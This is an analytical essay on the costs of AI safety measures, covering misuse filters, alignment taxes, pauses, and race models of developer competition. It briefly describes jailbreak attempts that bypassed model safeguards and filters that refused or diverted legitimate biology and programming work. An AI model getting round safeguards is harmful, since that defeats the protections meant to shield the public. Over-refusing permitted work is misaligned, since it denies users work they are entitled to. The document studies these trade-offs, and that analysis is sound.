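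If older models are good enough, offices should eventually move routine work to cheaper ones. There is little evidence that they already do. Alexashenko's account of companies switching is a forecast, and Raffel relies mainly on reports from programmers. Cost trends do favor switching. Raffel cites estimates that the cost of training the best models grows about fivefold a year, while the computing needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight months. Together, these estimates imply that the cost of training a leading model grows about 14-fold a year relative to the cost of training a model of fixed capability.

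If offices stop paying for the best models, developers will have to recover the cost of training them from customers such as lawyers and investors, who still need an advantage over others. Developers might then give more weight to the speed those customers want than to the reliability a benefits office wants. Offices would still benefit from safety work on the cheaper models they use.

An office needs to worry most about errors that affect many people in the same way. From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme checked the incomes of people on welfare by dividing their yearly earnings evenly between fortnights. Anyone with irregular work could appear to have earned too much while on benefits, and the government demanded repayment. In 2020 it agreed to refund A$721 million on 470,000 debts. A more capable system following the same rule would have made the same mistake, but comparing a few hundred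 debts with payslips would probably have exposed it.

Checking a random sample is a cheap way to find common errors. If auditors check *n* decisions and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about

3 / *n*

A run of 300 correct decisions suggests an error rate below 1%, and a run of 3,000 suggests one below 0.1%. Two officials who each check ten decisions an hour can check 3,000 in about a month.

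A random sample can easily miss an error that affects a small group. Suppose a system wrongly refuses the one applicant in a thousand who has a rare type of pension. A random sample of 300 applicants has a 74% chance of including none of them. Auditors therefore need to check unusual cases separately. They also need records of how the system reached each decision, so that they can find everyone affected by the same fault.

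A new model can make different mistakes from the old one, so the office has to repeat much of this work whenever it switches. Suppose the office makes a million decisions a year, and a new model would lower its error rate from 0.5% to 0.4%. Waiting a month for an audit would allow about 83 errors that the new model would have avoided. But if there is a 1% chance that the new model has a hidden fault that would harm 100,000 people before anyone noticed, using it without an audit would cause 1,000 errors on average. The office would do better to wait if the audit would probably find the fault.

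Some administrative work involves a contest, but often only for the applicants. An application for a research grant has to meet the rules and then beat other applications for a limited budget, so an applicant with a weaker model may lose the grant to one with a stronger model. The office awarding the grants only needs a system that can judge the applications fairly.

### Trading, lawsuits and sales

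High-frequency traders can accept almost no loss of speed. Aquilina and colleagues found that the average race to trade at an outdated share price was worth only about £2. But these races made up about a fifth of trading in the hundred largest companies on the London exchange, where they were worth roughly £100,000 a day in total. They estimated that such races were worth about $5 billion a year worldwide. Six firms won 82% of the races they studied.

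Other investors pay for these races between fast traders. Anyone who offers to buy or sell shares at a fixed price risks losing money to a faster trader when the market moves, so they ask for a better price to cover the risk. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would reduce this cost of trading by 17%.

The races happen because exchanges process orders one at a time, as they arrive. An exchange could instead collect orders briefly and process them together, a system called frequent batch auctions. Suppose a trader adds a safety check that takes 20 millionths of a second. In the present system, the trader would lose most races to an otherwise equally fast rival. If the exchange processed orders every tenth of a second, the check would make the trader miss a batch only about once in 5,000 times. The exchange's rules therefore largely determine how much a safety check costs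 the trader.

Traders still have good reasons to test their software before they use it. In August 2012 the American firm Knight Capital started using faulty trading software and lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. A firm that earns £2 per race would have to win well over a hundred million races to make that much. Testing before release doesn't slow down trades afterwards, so it is practical even for a firm competing over millionths of a second.

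Lawsuits and sales are contests too, but they are less sensitive to small differences in capability. In court, a model that invents a precedent can do more harm than one that writes a duller argument. Delay can be more serious for both lawyers and sellers. A court won't usually move a hearing because a lawyer's software isn't ready, and a customer who signs a three-year contract with a rival may be unavailable until it ends.

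### What a performance cost and a delay would do

Suppose a safety measure makes an AI system need 10% more computing or time for the same work. Another measure leaves the system just as fast, but its users have to wait three months before they can start using it. The effects would be roughly these:

| Use | 10% performance cost | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Working out a protein's shape | Slightly higher computing costs | About 0.6% fewer citations on average |
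| Proving a famous theorem first | About nine more hours | Credit probably lost |
| Designing a drug | Slightly higher computing costs | Up to three months' longer wait for patients |
| Routine office work | Slightly higher computing costs | Three months of savings lost |
| Lawsuits | A little more money or time for each case | No help in hearings before then |
| Sales | Somewhat higher prices or lower profits | Some customers lost to rivals |
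| High-frequency trading | Most close races lost | Three months of profits lost |

The figure for proteins assumes that a three-month delay adds a 3% chance of losing to a rival, on top of the 3% chance in the months before publication now. The figure would be higher for a protein that many teams were studying, or if AI let rivals work much faster. The nine hours for the theorem are 10% of OpenAI's 88-hour search, and OpenAI could have avoided that delay by running more copies of its model.

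A 10% increase in the price of running a model would not affect an office for long. If the price for a given quality falls ninefold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed, the increase disappears in about 16 days. The delay would be a larger loss. If AI saves each civil servant 26 minutes a day, a three-month delay would lose about 26 hours per person. Taxpayers would bear that loss, and a government should accept it only if the safety work is worth more, but no rival would gain from it.

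For a trader, a slower system is worse than a three-month delay. The system would react in 110 millionths of a second instead of 100, and the winner's usual margin is 5 to 10. The trader would keep losing races every day until it removed the safety measure or found another way to speed up. After the delay, it could compete as before, unless its rivals had bought faster equipment in the meantime. A company trying to be first to prove a famous theorem would prefer the slower system, since it could easily spare nine hours but not three months.

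## How large safety costs are and where they can be borne

The 10% performance loss and the three-month delay were only illustrations. Developers have since published some real figures, and several are much smaller. For example, a filter against misuse can now add as little as 1% to the computing a model needs. But a safety measure that has little effect on average can still make a model nearly useless to some customers. A government can also take a model off the market if it thinks the safeguards are too weak.

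### Whether 10% is too much

Leike measures a performance cost by the extra computing a safer model needs to match the old performance. This measure leaves out time. A model that writes two answers and keeps the better one has a cost of 100%, but it can write both at once on twice as many chips, so the user waits no longer. A model that has to think for twice as long has the same cost, but the user waits longer. The measure also can't account for refusals, because no amount of computing will produce an answer from a model that declines to give one.

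Leike thought a safety cost of even 10% might be prohibitive in the market for language models. Current prices suggest this is true only of models customers see as interchangeable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a mode that works up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the normal price, so the company must expect some customers to pay 100% more for speed. Anthropic also sold Fable 5 at more than ten times the price of a Chinese model that beat it in a web design test.

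However, buyers benefit from speed themselves, while much of the benefit of safety goes to other people. A bank may pay extra for a model that makes fewer mistakes, but it has little reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help with biological weapons.

### What misuse filters cost

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on such refusals. Its filters check conversations for dangerous content, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. In tests with prompts designed to get around the model's safeguards, the first version cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. It needed 23.7% more computing and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%, which Anthropic couldn't distinguish from chance. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new version needs about 1% more computing and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests.

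Testers spent over 1,700 hours trying to break the new version, about a year's work for one person. Attackers can lose performance too, since some tricks for getting past the earlier filters lowered the model's score on a science test from 74% to as little as 32%.

Filters can reduce a model's performance much more in some uses than in others. One example is Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. When its filters detect a risky topic, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests, the filters lowered Fable 5's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56%, dropping it from second place to 94th. On a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those it answered itself, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5. With the diverted tasks included, Fable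 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%.

Anthropic made the filters this broad to avoid delaying the model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology requests at launch, and that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months. An eight-week delay would have deprived every user of eight weeks of Fable 5. Over the same period, filters that trigger in 5% of sessions deprive the average user of less than three days of use, even if the weaker model's answers are worth nothing.

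Biologists bore most of that loss. In August Anthropic cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%, but Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. A low average loss across users doesn't help a drug company racing for a patent if the filters block its own work. The company would need the version with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic gives to organisations it has checked.

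Competition seems to have pushed Anthropic to make its filters cheaper and more precise, but not to remove them. In its September release, the company cut some prices and adjusted its safety measures, which Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presents as a response to customers' concerns.

### When safety training makes a model better

Safety training changes the model itself and can improve the product. The best-known case is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on people's ratings of its answers. Leike reports in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that people on average preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. His rough guess is that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3.

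But this training taught the model both to follow instructions, which customers want, and to avoid harmful answers, which can lead it to refuse legitimate requests. As Leike points out, the comparison didn't account for such restrictions. A model trained only to be helpful might have done even better.

Safety training also affects some skills more than others. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, offers a geometric explanation. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Safety training moves the point in one direction, and improving a skill would move it in another. If *α* is the angle between the two directions, Young defines the tax rate on that skill as

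*τ* = cos²*α*

If the developer refuses to give up any of the skill, it can still achieve this share of the safety improvement it could otherwise have made:

√(1 − *τ*)

When safety and a skill are at 90 degrees to each other, the tax rate is zero and making the model safer doesn't reduce the skill. At 80 degrees the rate is 3%, and the developer can still get 98% of the safety improvement without losing any skill. At 60 degrees the rate is 25%, and the developer can get 87%. Young expects accidental overlaps between safety and a skill to shrink as models get larger, because larger models have more room to keep them apart, but a larger model won't help if the two really conflict.

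The theory assumes that safety and skills correspond to straight lines inside a model, which is at best approximately true. The theory is consistent with an earlier experiment that Young cites, in which safety training lowered most test scores by less than 1% but some mathematics and programming scores by up to 2.67%. AI companies compete hard in both subjects, so a small average drop may understate the pressure on them to do less safety training.

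### Ten times the computing for alignment research

Leike thought developers could accept far higher performance costs in an AI that does alignment research, because it doesn't have to compete for customers. For example, if an unaligned AI could do the alignment work for a new model with computing worth 1% of the model's development cost, a safer AI that needed 1,000% more computing would raise that share to only 11%. Leike concluded that a tenfold or even hundredfold cost could be acceptable, depending on how much alignment work there is.

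The conclusion depends heavily on the 1% estimate. If the safer AI made alignment work a hundred times as expensive, that work would cost as much as developing the model. It would still be affordable if it had started at 0.1%. Leike also warns that costs could compound, because each generation of AI would help to align the next. If the safer AI needed twice as much computing as an unaligned one in the first generation, four times as much in the second and so on, alignment work that started at 1% of the development cost would reach 32% in the fifth.

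Alternatively, researchers might find a method that works for all later models and have to pay for it only once. Leike thought the important question would then be whether humanity could raise the money in time. Suppose the research would cost $1 billion with an unaligned AI and people could raise $50 billion. They could afford the research if using an aligned AI made it ten times as expensive, but not a hundred times.

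Time is a constraint as well as money. Leike added that alignment research has to keep up with capabilities, or developers will have to slow down or pause. Needing ten times as much computation can easily cause a delay. On the same chips, a month of research would take ten months. With ten times as many chips it could still take one month, but only if the AI can do the extra work in parallel, for instance by writing ten answers at once. More chips don't help if each experiment depends on the result of the previous one.

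By September 2026, Amodei was convinced that spending more on preventing risks was no longer enough, and that developers had to slow capabilities so prevention could keep up. If he is right, developers are already shorter of time than of money. Alignment research may face no competition in the market, but capability research does, and both need the same chips. A lab with spare chips or a long lead can bear a tenfold cost much more easily than one that is struggling to keep up.

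### Spending it on the dangerous actions

Developers can also limit a high cost to a small part of a model's work. One proposal is to reserve very expensive, thoroughly checked AI systems for the few actions that could cause a catastrophe. If such a system needs *m* times the usual computing and handles a share *f* of all actions, the extra cost is

*f* × (*m* − 1)

| Share of actions | Extra cost at 10 times the computing | Extra cost at 100 times |
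|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 9.9% |
| 1% | 9% | 99% |
| 5% | 45% | 495% |

A safety measure that multiplies the computing for an action by 100 therefore adds only about 10% to total computing if it is applied to one action in a thousand. But a developer that can't tell which actions are dangerous, and applies the measure to 1% of them to be safe, almost doubles its computing. The formula also assumes that all actions are about equally long. If the dangerous 0.1% are longer and normally use 2% of the computing, the measure adds 198% to the total.

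Anthropic's newer filters save compute in a similar way. A check that uses very little compute runs on every conversation, and one that uses more runs only on those that look suspicious. Developers can also reorganise the work so that fewer actions are dangerous. Most companies let only a few employees make payments from their bank account, and everyone else has to send those employees a request. An AI lab could similarly allow only its most thoroughly checked system to change the code that trains the next model.

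This approach works much better for an office, where most work is harmless, than for an autonomous weapon, where nearly every decision to fire could kill the wrong person. It may also do little to reduce safety costs in AI research if most of the work goes into building a more dangerous successor. So the approach reduces safety costs least in some of the contests where high safety costs most weaken an actor's position.

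### Why the timing of the cost matters

The cost of keeping a technology safe can change as the technology becomes more capable. Engineers only have to solve some safety problems once. After someone invents a fire-resistant material, builders can use it in larger buildings at little extra cost. Computer security, by contrast, needs continuing work because new systems bring new flaws.

Weak AI systems can't do much harm, so their developers need to spend little on safety compared with capability. The share of spending that safety requires may peak when systems become dangerous and nobody yet knows how to make them safe, then fall to a long-run level as researchers find better methods. The peak might come when AI is moderately better than people at research and strategy. At that stage, AI might speed up capability research more than safety research, because capability progress is easier to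 measure.

Nobody has measured this curve, and it may have several peaks. Anthropic's filters followed a similar pattern on a small scale, raising many false alarms at first and fewer as the company improved them. But when Fable 5.1 turned out to be better at hacking than Fable 5, Anthropic widened the filters' safety margin. Even then, they raised fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch.

A peak does the most damage during a close race. Suppose a lab would need *T* months to get through the dangerous stage if it did only capability research. If its staff and chips are fixed, and it spends *r* times as much on safety as on capability, the stage takes *T* × (1 + *r*) months. The delay is therefore

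delay = *T* × *r*

A lab that is *L* months ahead of a rival who does no safety work can stay ahead only if *r* is less than *L* / *T*. For a stage of six months, the formula gives these results:

| Safety spending, compared with capability spending | Delay, and the lead needed to bear it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9 days |
| 25% | 1.5 months |
| 100% | 6 months |
| 300% | 18 months |

A lab with a two-month lead can spend up to a third as much on safety as on capability. If the peak requires equal spending on both, the lab must either skip two-thirds of the necessary safety work or let its rival overtake it. With an eight-month lead, it could do all of the work and still be two months ahead. A long-run safety cost of 5% is much easier to bear, since a rival that skipped it would gain only nine days in six months. Safety research done before the peak also reduces how much a lab has to spend when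 the race is closest.

### What Anthropic's pause cost

Anthropic's recent delay lets us estimate how much a pause sets back a leading lab. Anthropic will start training its next model in January 2027 at the earliest, instead of November 2026. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are so close together.

Anthropic is also accepting other costs. It is moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to alignment, security and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters had improved, and it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for capability research. Amodei expects continuing smaller-scale research to make up some of the lost time, but far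 from all of it.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect a much smaller effect. Lifland reports that in their model, the training pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though they think this is slightly too low. The estimate could be consistent with Amodei's. Anthropic's next model could be weeks late while the more dangerous models that follow are almost on time, because researchers kept improving their methods during the pause.

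The same model gives a larger effect for the waiting period, assuming that developers keep applying it as AI takes over more of the research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures aren't independent evidence. The table compares the estimates:

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
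|---|---|---|
| Six-week pause in training, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | AI able to do nearly all office work | About 4 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |

Waiting a day before using each new model delays superintelligence by more than two days, because every wait slows the work of building the next model. The delay isn't longer, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime, and it is only slightly worse.

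How much the pause hurts Anthropic depends on what it is competing for. With the contest sensitivity Gan assumed, a developer level with one rival has a 50% chance of winning the prize. Arriving six weeks late would reduce that chance to about 47%, and arriving three days late would reduce it to 49.8%. If the first to arrive took the whole prize, a developer even three days late could lose it. Investors don't seem to expect that. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. This is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons and the announcement also included Amodei's proposals for new laws.

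Amodei also argues that a company can recover part of what it spends on safety. Some people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Those companies then often become more interested in the practice. If they adopt it, Anthropic and its competitors both bear the cost.

If the forecasters are right, the pause gives the rest of the world only two or three extra days to prepare, so most of its benefit would have to come from the work Anthropic does in the meantime. A hundred people can do about twelve person-years of work in six weeks, and they can improve security before there is a new model to steal.

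### When a system has to be safe to be sold

A developer may also need safety measures to earn anything at all. If a regulator or customer requires a certain level of safety, the reward has two thresholds, one for capability and one for safety. A developer that saves money on safety may then lose the whole reward, however capable its system is.

Anthropic lost access to its market in this way in June. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got around the model's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. The government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't check its users' nationality in time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

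Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days, with a new filter that blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also flagged more harmless programming requests. Anthropic had good reason to accept some extra false alarms, because losing every session for 19 days reduces use as much as losing 5% of sessions for more than a year.

Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and concluded that the technique hadn't exposed any uniquely dangerous abilities. If that is right, the suspension did little to protect the public. A safety requirement gives developers a much better incentive when they know in advance what it requires.

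A good average safety record may not be enough to meet such a requirement. If a company's driverless taxis crash much less often than human drivers but can't reliably recognise a road closed for repairs, a regulator could reasonably bar them from freeways until they can. A low crash rate doesn't show that a car can handle an unusual situation.

While the ban lasted, the company could spend a month on the problem without giving up any freeway rides, because it wasn't allowed to offer them. It could still lose customers to a competitor whose cars were allowed on the freeway. But a competitor that had to meet the same standard couldn't get ahead by skipping the work.

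## Whether competition for position leads to less safety

Without a common standard, a developer may be able to get ahead by skipping safety work. People who worry about an AI race expect developers to do this whenever the reward goes to whoever is ahead. Mathematical models support this expectation, but only under certain assumptions about how much safety work slows a developer down. Experiments and real competitions give weaker and more mixed support.

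### The original race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ* (mu). The team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is

score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety.

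A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. Here *e* is the enmity between teams, which measures how relative the reward is. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. At *e* = 0, a team loses nothing when a careful rival wins, so it has no reason to cut its own safety.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). To overtake, the second team would have to lower its safety to just under *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. That would also be its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*) × *s*. The two options are equally good when

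*s* = Δ / *e*

If the leader were any safer than this, the second team would reduce its own safety and overtake it. With a lead of 0.3, the leader can choose up to 30% safety when *e* = 1 and up to 60% when *e* = 0.5, so the same lead allows more safety when losing is less painful.

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
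|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rival teams and more enmity between them both increase the danger. So does knowing more about each other's progress, because teams that know the race is close have more reason to cut corners on safety.

More enmity always reduces safety, but adding teams can make disaster less likely. With *μ* = 5, *e* = 0.5 and teams that know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

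The model also assumes that complete safety takes a whole point off a team's score. If it took off only a tenth of a point, the 67% in the bottom right of the table would fall to about 12%. A strongly relative reward is therefore much less dangerous when safety measures take little off a team's score, as is now true of some misuse filters.

Other models change the prize. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, let the winner promise part of its profits to good causes. If the winner gives away a share *τ* (tau), and teams consider a donation *d* times as bad as a disaster, enmity shrinks to

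*e* × (1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τd*)

Suppose enmity starts at 1, the winner gives away half, and *d* = 0.4. Enmity falls to 0.625, and a leader that is 0.3 ahead can maintain 48% safety instead of 30%.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different argument. If a catastrophe hurts every company equally, whoever causes it, the harm doesn't affect each company's decision about whether to move first. A large enough prize for the winner can then make companies deploy early even when they expect to lose on average. Sharing the prize removes the pressure to deploy early.

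The prize also has to be large compared with what developers earn along the way. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, describe a model in which developers tend to copy whatever strategy pays best. Skipping precautions makes a developer *s* times as fast but may cause a disaster that costs it everything. When the final prize dominates, everyone would do better with precautions, yet unsafe development spreads, if the probability of disaster is between

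1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*)

For a developer that is 1.5 times as fast without precautions, that means between 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose safety without any rule. When the prize is far away and steady income matters more, developers may instead take more precautions than would be best for everyone.

### A prize for speed and a shared danger

The teams in Armstrong's model do less safety work to win. In Gan's model, three labs always spend 5% of their computing power on safety research and divide the rest between capability research and customers. The danger comes from how fast they move through takeoff, the period that begins with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

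The danger at each moment, called the hazard, is

hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of having a system at the current level of capability, *k* × speed is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet, and *S* is safety knowledge. One year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

Slowing down gives the labs more time to learn, but also more months with dangerous systems. If they learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow them down.

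A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If there is none, each lab keeps a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3*B*. Labs that arrive together have a 33.3% chance each. With the sensitivity Gan fitted, 0.075 per month, a lab that arrives one month before two level rivals has a chance of

1 / (1 + 2 × e^(−0.075)) = 35.0%

A month's lead therefore adds only 1.7 percentage points, but that raises the lab's expected value from 2*B* to about 2.05*B*, a gain of 2.5%. Getting the money a month sooner is worth another 0.25%, so the lab gains 2.75% in total.

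The lab weighs this gain against the danger, but it counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds. It will therefore accept another month of delay only if that lowers the total hazard over the whole period by at least three times 2.75%, or about 0.083. (A total hazard of 1.39 means a 75% chance of catastrophe.) Under a common rule, all three labs wait together, so no lab's chance of the prize changes and all the hazard counts. Another month of delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard by just 0.0025.

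This difference produces very different races:

| What guides the labs | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contest, with each lab counting a third of its hazard | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A contest, with each lab counting all of its hazard | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, with each lab counting a third of its hazard | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
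| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

How much of the danger comes from the contest depends on what we remove first. If we end the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the 6% under the common rule. If we first make each lab count all of its hazard, the chance falls to 33%, and ending the contest then lowers it to 6%, which is only 39% of the total fall from 75%. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the fall.

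The order matters because the two causes multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard behaves as if every benefit of speed, including a better chance of winning the prize, were three times as large. Without either cause, the other has much less effect.

Stronger competition makes the race more dangerous. With half the sensitivity, the takeoff period lasts 29 months and the chance of catastrophe is 49%. With twice the sensitivity, the period lasts 15 months and the chance is 81%. At the original sensitivity, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs and 81% with four or five.

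Labs respond to more safety research by going faster, which offsets some of the benefit. If all three labs use 25% of their computing for safety instead of 5%, they also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1%. Gan therefore expects little effect on speed from the accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit how fast anyone goes.

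Restraint by a single lab also reduces the chance of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If one lab alone cuts its capability research to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would bring. Labs would slow to the same pace without a rule if they all published their capability findings immediately, since nobody could get ahead. In practice they would publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could read the ones they published.

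### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's inputs are illustrative. The starting danger of 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Because Gan fitted the sensitivity to an assumed 50% share for capability research, the contest necessarily accounts for whatever the other causes don't. With a starting danger of 25%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if removed first, 20% if removed second, and 44% on average.

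No sensitivity fits if the starting danger is below about 11.8%, because the labs would spend more than half their computing on capability research even without a contest. They want the money sooner and don't count all of the hazard. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although the researchers weren't assuming a takeoff at full speed. Real labs might therefore be going fast mainly because they think the danger is small, in which case a weaker contest wouldn't slow them much.

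The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger is then spread over fewer months, so getting through them faster avoids more of it. If we keep the sensitivity at 0.075 anyway, the labs put 95% of their computing into capability research.

The 69 months are also extreme. A common rule that leaves 0.06% of computing for capability research is close to a halt, and the model doesn't count what customers lose by waiting for better AI. If the rule is allowed to delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe is 47%, which is still a large improvement on 75% but much higher than 6%.

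### People in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and had each run an imaginary company. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player one step forward, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more straight away.

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied shared them. But a winner could lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds they had played Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

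The researchers' main preregistered predictions were that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who took more risks in a separate test would play Unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction.

The rules of the game may explain the first result. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the whole prize, because a half-step lead is enough. A player who makes that move can expect about 103 units if the maximum risk is 60% and 99 if it is 90%, compared with 59 if both always play Safe. The higher risk therefore hardly changes the temptation to play Unsafe.

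Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that people responded to their rival's last move. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played Unsafe.

Position had a weaker effect. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced that player's odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). That is weak support for the title's claim that falling behind "drives" unsafe development, and the researchers warn that the analysis can't establish causes.

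Every pair also competed for the same prize under the same rules. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend reducing competitive pressure, but they didn't vary it, so they can't show that people would play more safely for a smaller prize or without a rival. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up in which language models play the game, also keeps the prize at 100 and varies the risk.

### Experiments and car races with different prizes

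Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2016), in *Grind or Gamble?*, did vary the prize. They put 237 people in groups of three and asked them to imagine firing an old cannon as far as possible. Players could pay to move the cannon forward, which improved every shot. They could also pay for a longer barrel, which made both very long and very short shots more likely without improving the average. The prizes always added up to 360 Danish crowns, but the researchers divided them in four ways:

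| Prizes for first, second and third | Average spending level on better shots | Average spending level on riskier shots |
|---|---|---|
| 360, 0, 0 | 17.5 | 5.5 |
| 210, 120, 30 | 17.3 | 4.8 |
| 180, 180, 0 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| 150, 120, 90 | 13.8 | 3.9 |

People gambled most when the winner took everything, but they didn't try significantly harder than under the second or third scheme. With practice, they gambled somewhat less under every scheme except winner-take-all.

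All four schemes reward rank, so how a relative reward is divided among the ranks matters as well as its size. A terrible shot is no worse than a mediocre one when second and third place both earn nothing, but it is much worse when only the last player loses. Similarly, an AI lab may take fewer chances if it can run a good business in second place but an accident would ruin it. It has less to lose from an accident if second place means bankruptcy anyway.

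The number of rivals matters in experiments too. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) designed tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive one, fewer than 10% of people played that strategy in the first rounds. Participants took significantly less risk when they had fewer rivals or when they no longer saw what the winners had done. Armstrong's model also predicts more danger with more rivals and more information, though the information in the model is about capabilities.

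Players in these experiments gambled only with their own results. Racing drivers can also injure other people, which makes them a closer comparison for AI safety. Becker and Huselid (1992), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, studied 28 American stock-car races from 1990. They measured danger by the number of caution laps, which drivers complete at reduced speed while crews clear the track. They measured the difference in prizes by the gap between the average winnings of the top 20 drivers and those of everyone else.

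Overall, a bigger prize gap had almost no effect on caution laps. But when the gap was already very large, another $1,000 was associated with 4.5 more caution laps, an increase of over 10%. At smaller gaps, another $1,000 was associated with about five fewer, as if drivers became more careful. The increase comes from at most three races with exceptional prizes, and including the Daytona race, which had the largest purse, made the pattern much weaker.

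Bigger prize gaps have a clearer effect on speed. *Prize Structure and Performance* (Humphreys and Frick, 2019) studied 1,114 races from 1975 to 2009 and found higher average speeds in those with larger gaps. *Tournament Chasing NASCAR Style* (Wood, O'Roark and Demblowski, 2012) found more accidents in the races that decide the season's championship. These accidents weren't concentrated among drivers in particular positions, so fear of falling behind doesn't easily explain them.

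Hill and Stein found that scientists did poorer work on the proteins most likely to attract rivals. This is stronger evidence from outside the laboratory, although a poor protein structure seldom injures anyone. Together with the cannon experiment, it makes it plausible that competition does harm when the winner gets most of the prize and hurrying helps to win it. It doesn't show how large the effect is among AI developers.

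### Safety policies that depend on rivals

AI companies have written down how a rival's behaviour might change their own safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety frameworks of thirteen developers as they stood in October 2025. At least six of the developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) judged risk partly by comparison with other developers' models. Such a company might weaken its safeguards if a competitor released an equally capable model with weaker ones. Companies revise these frameworks often, so later versions may differ.

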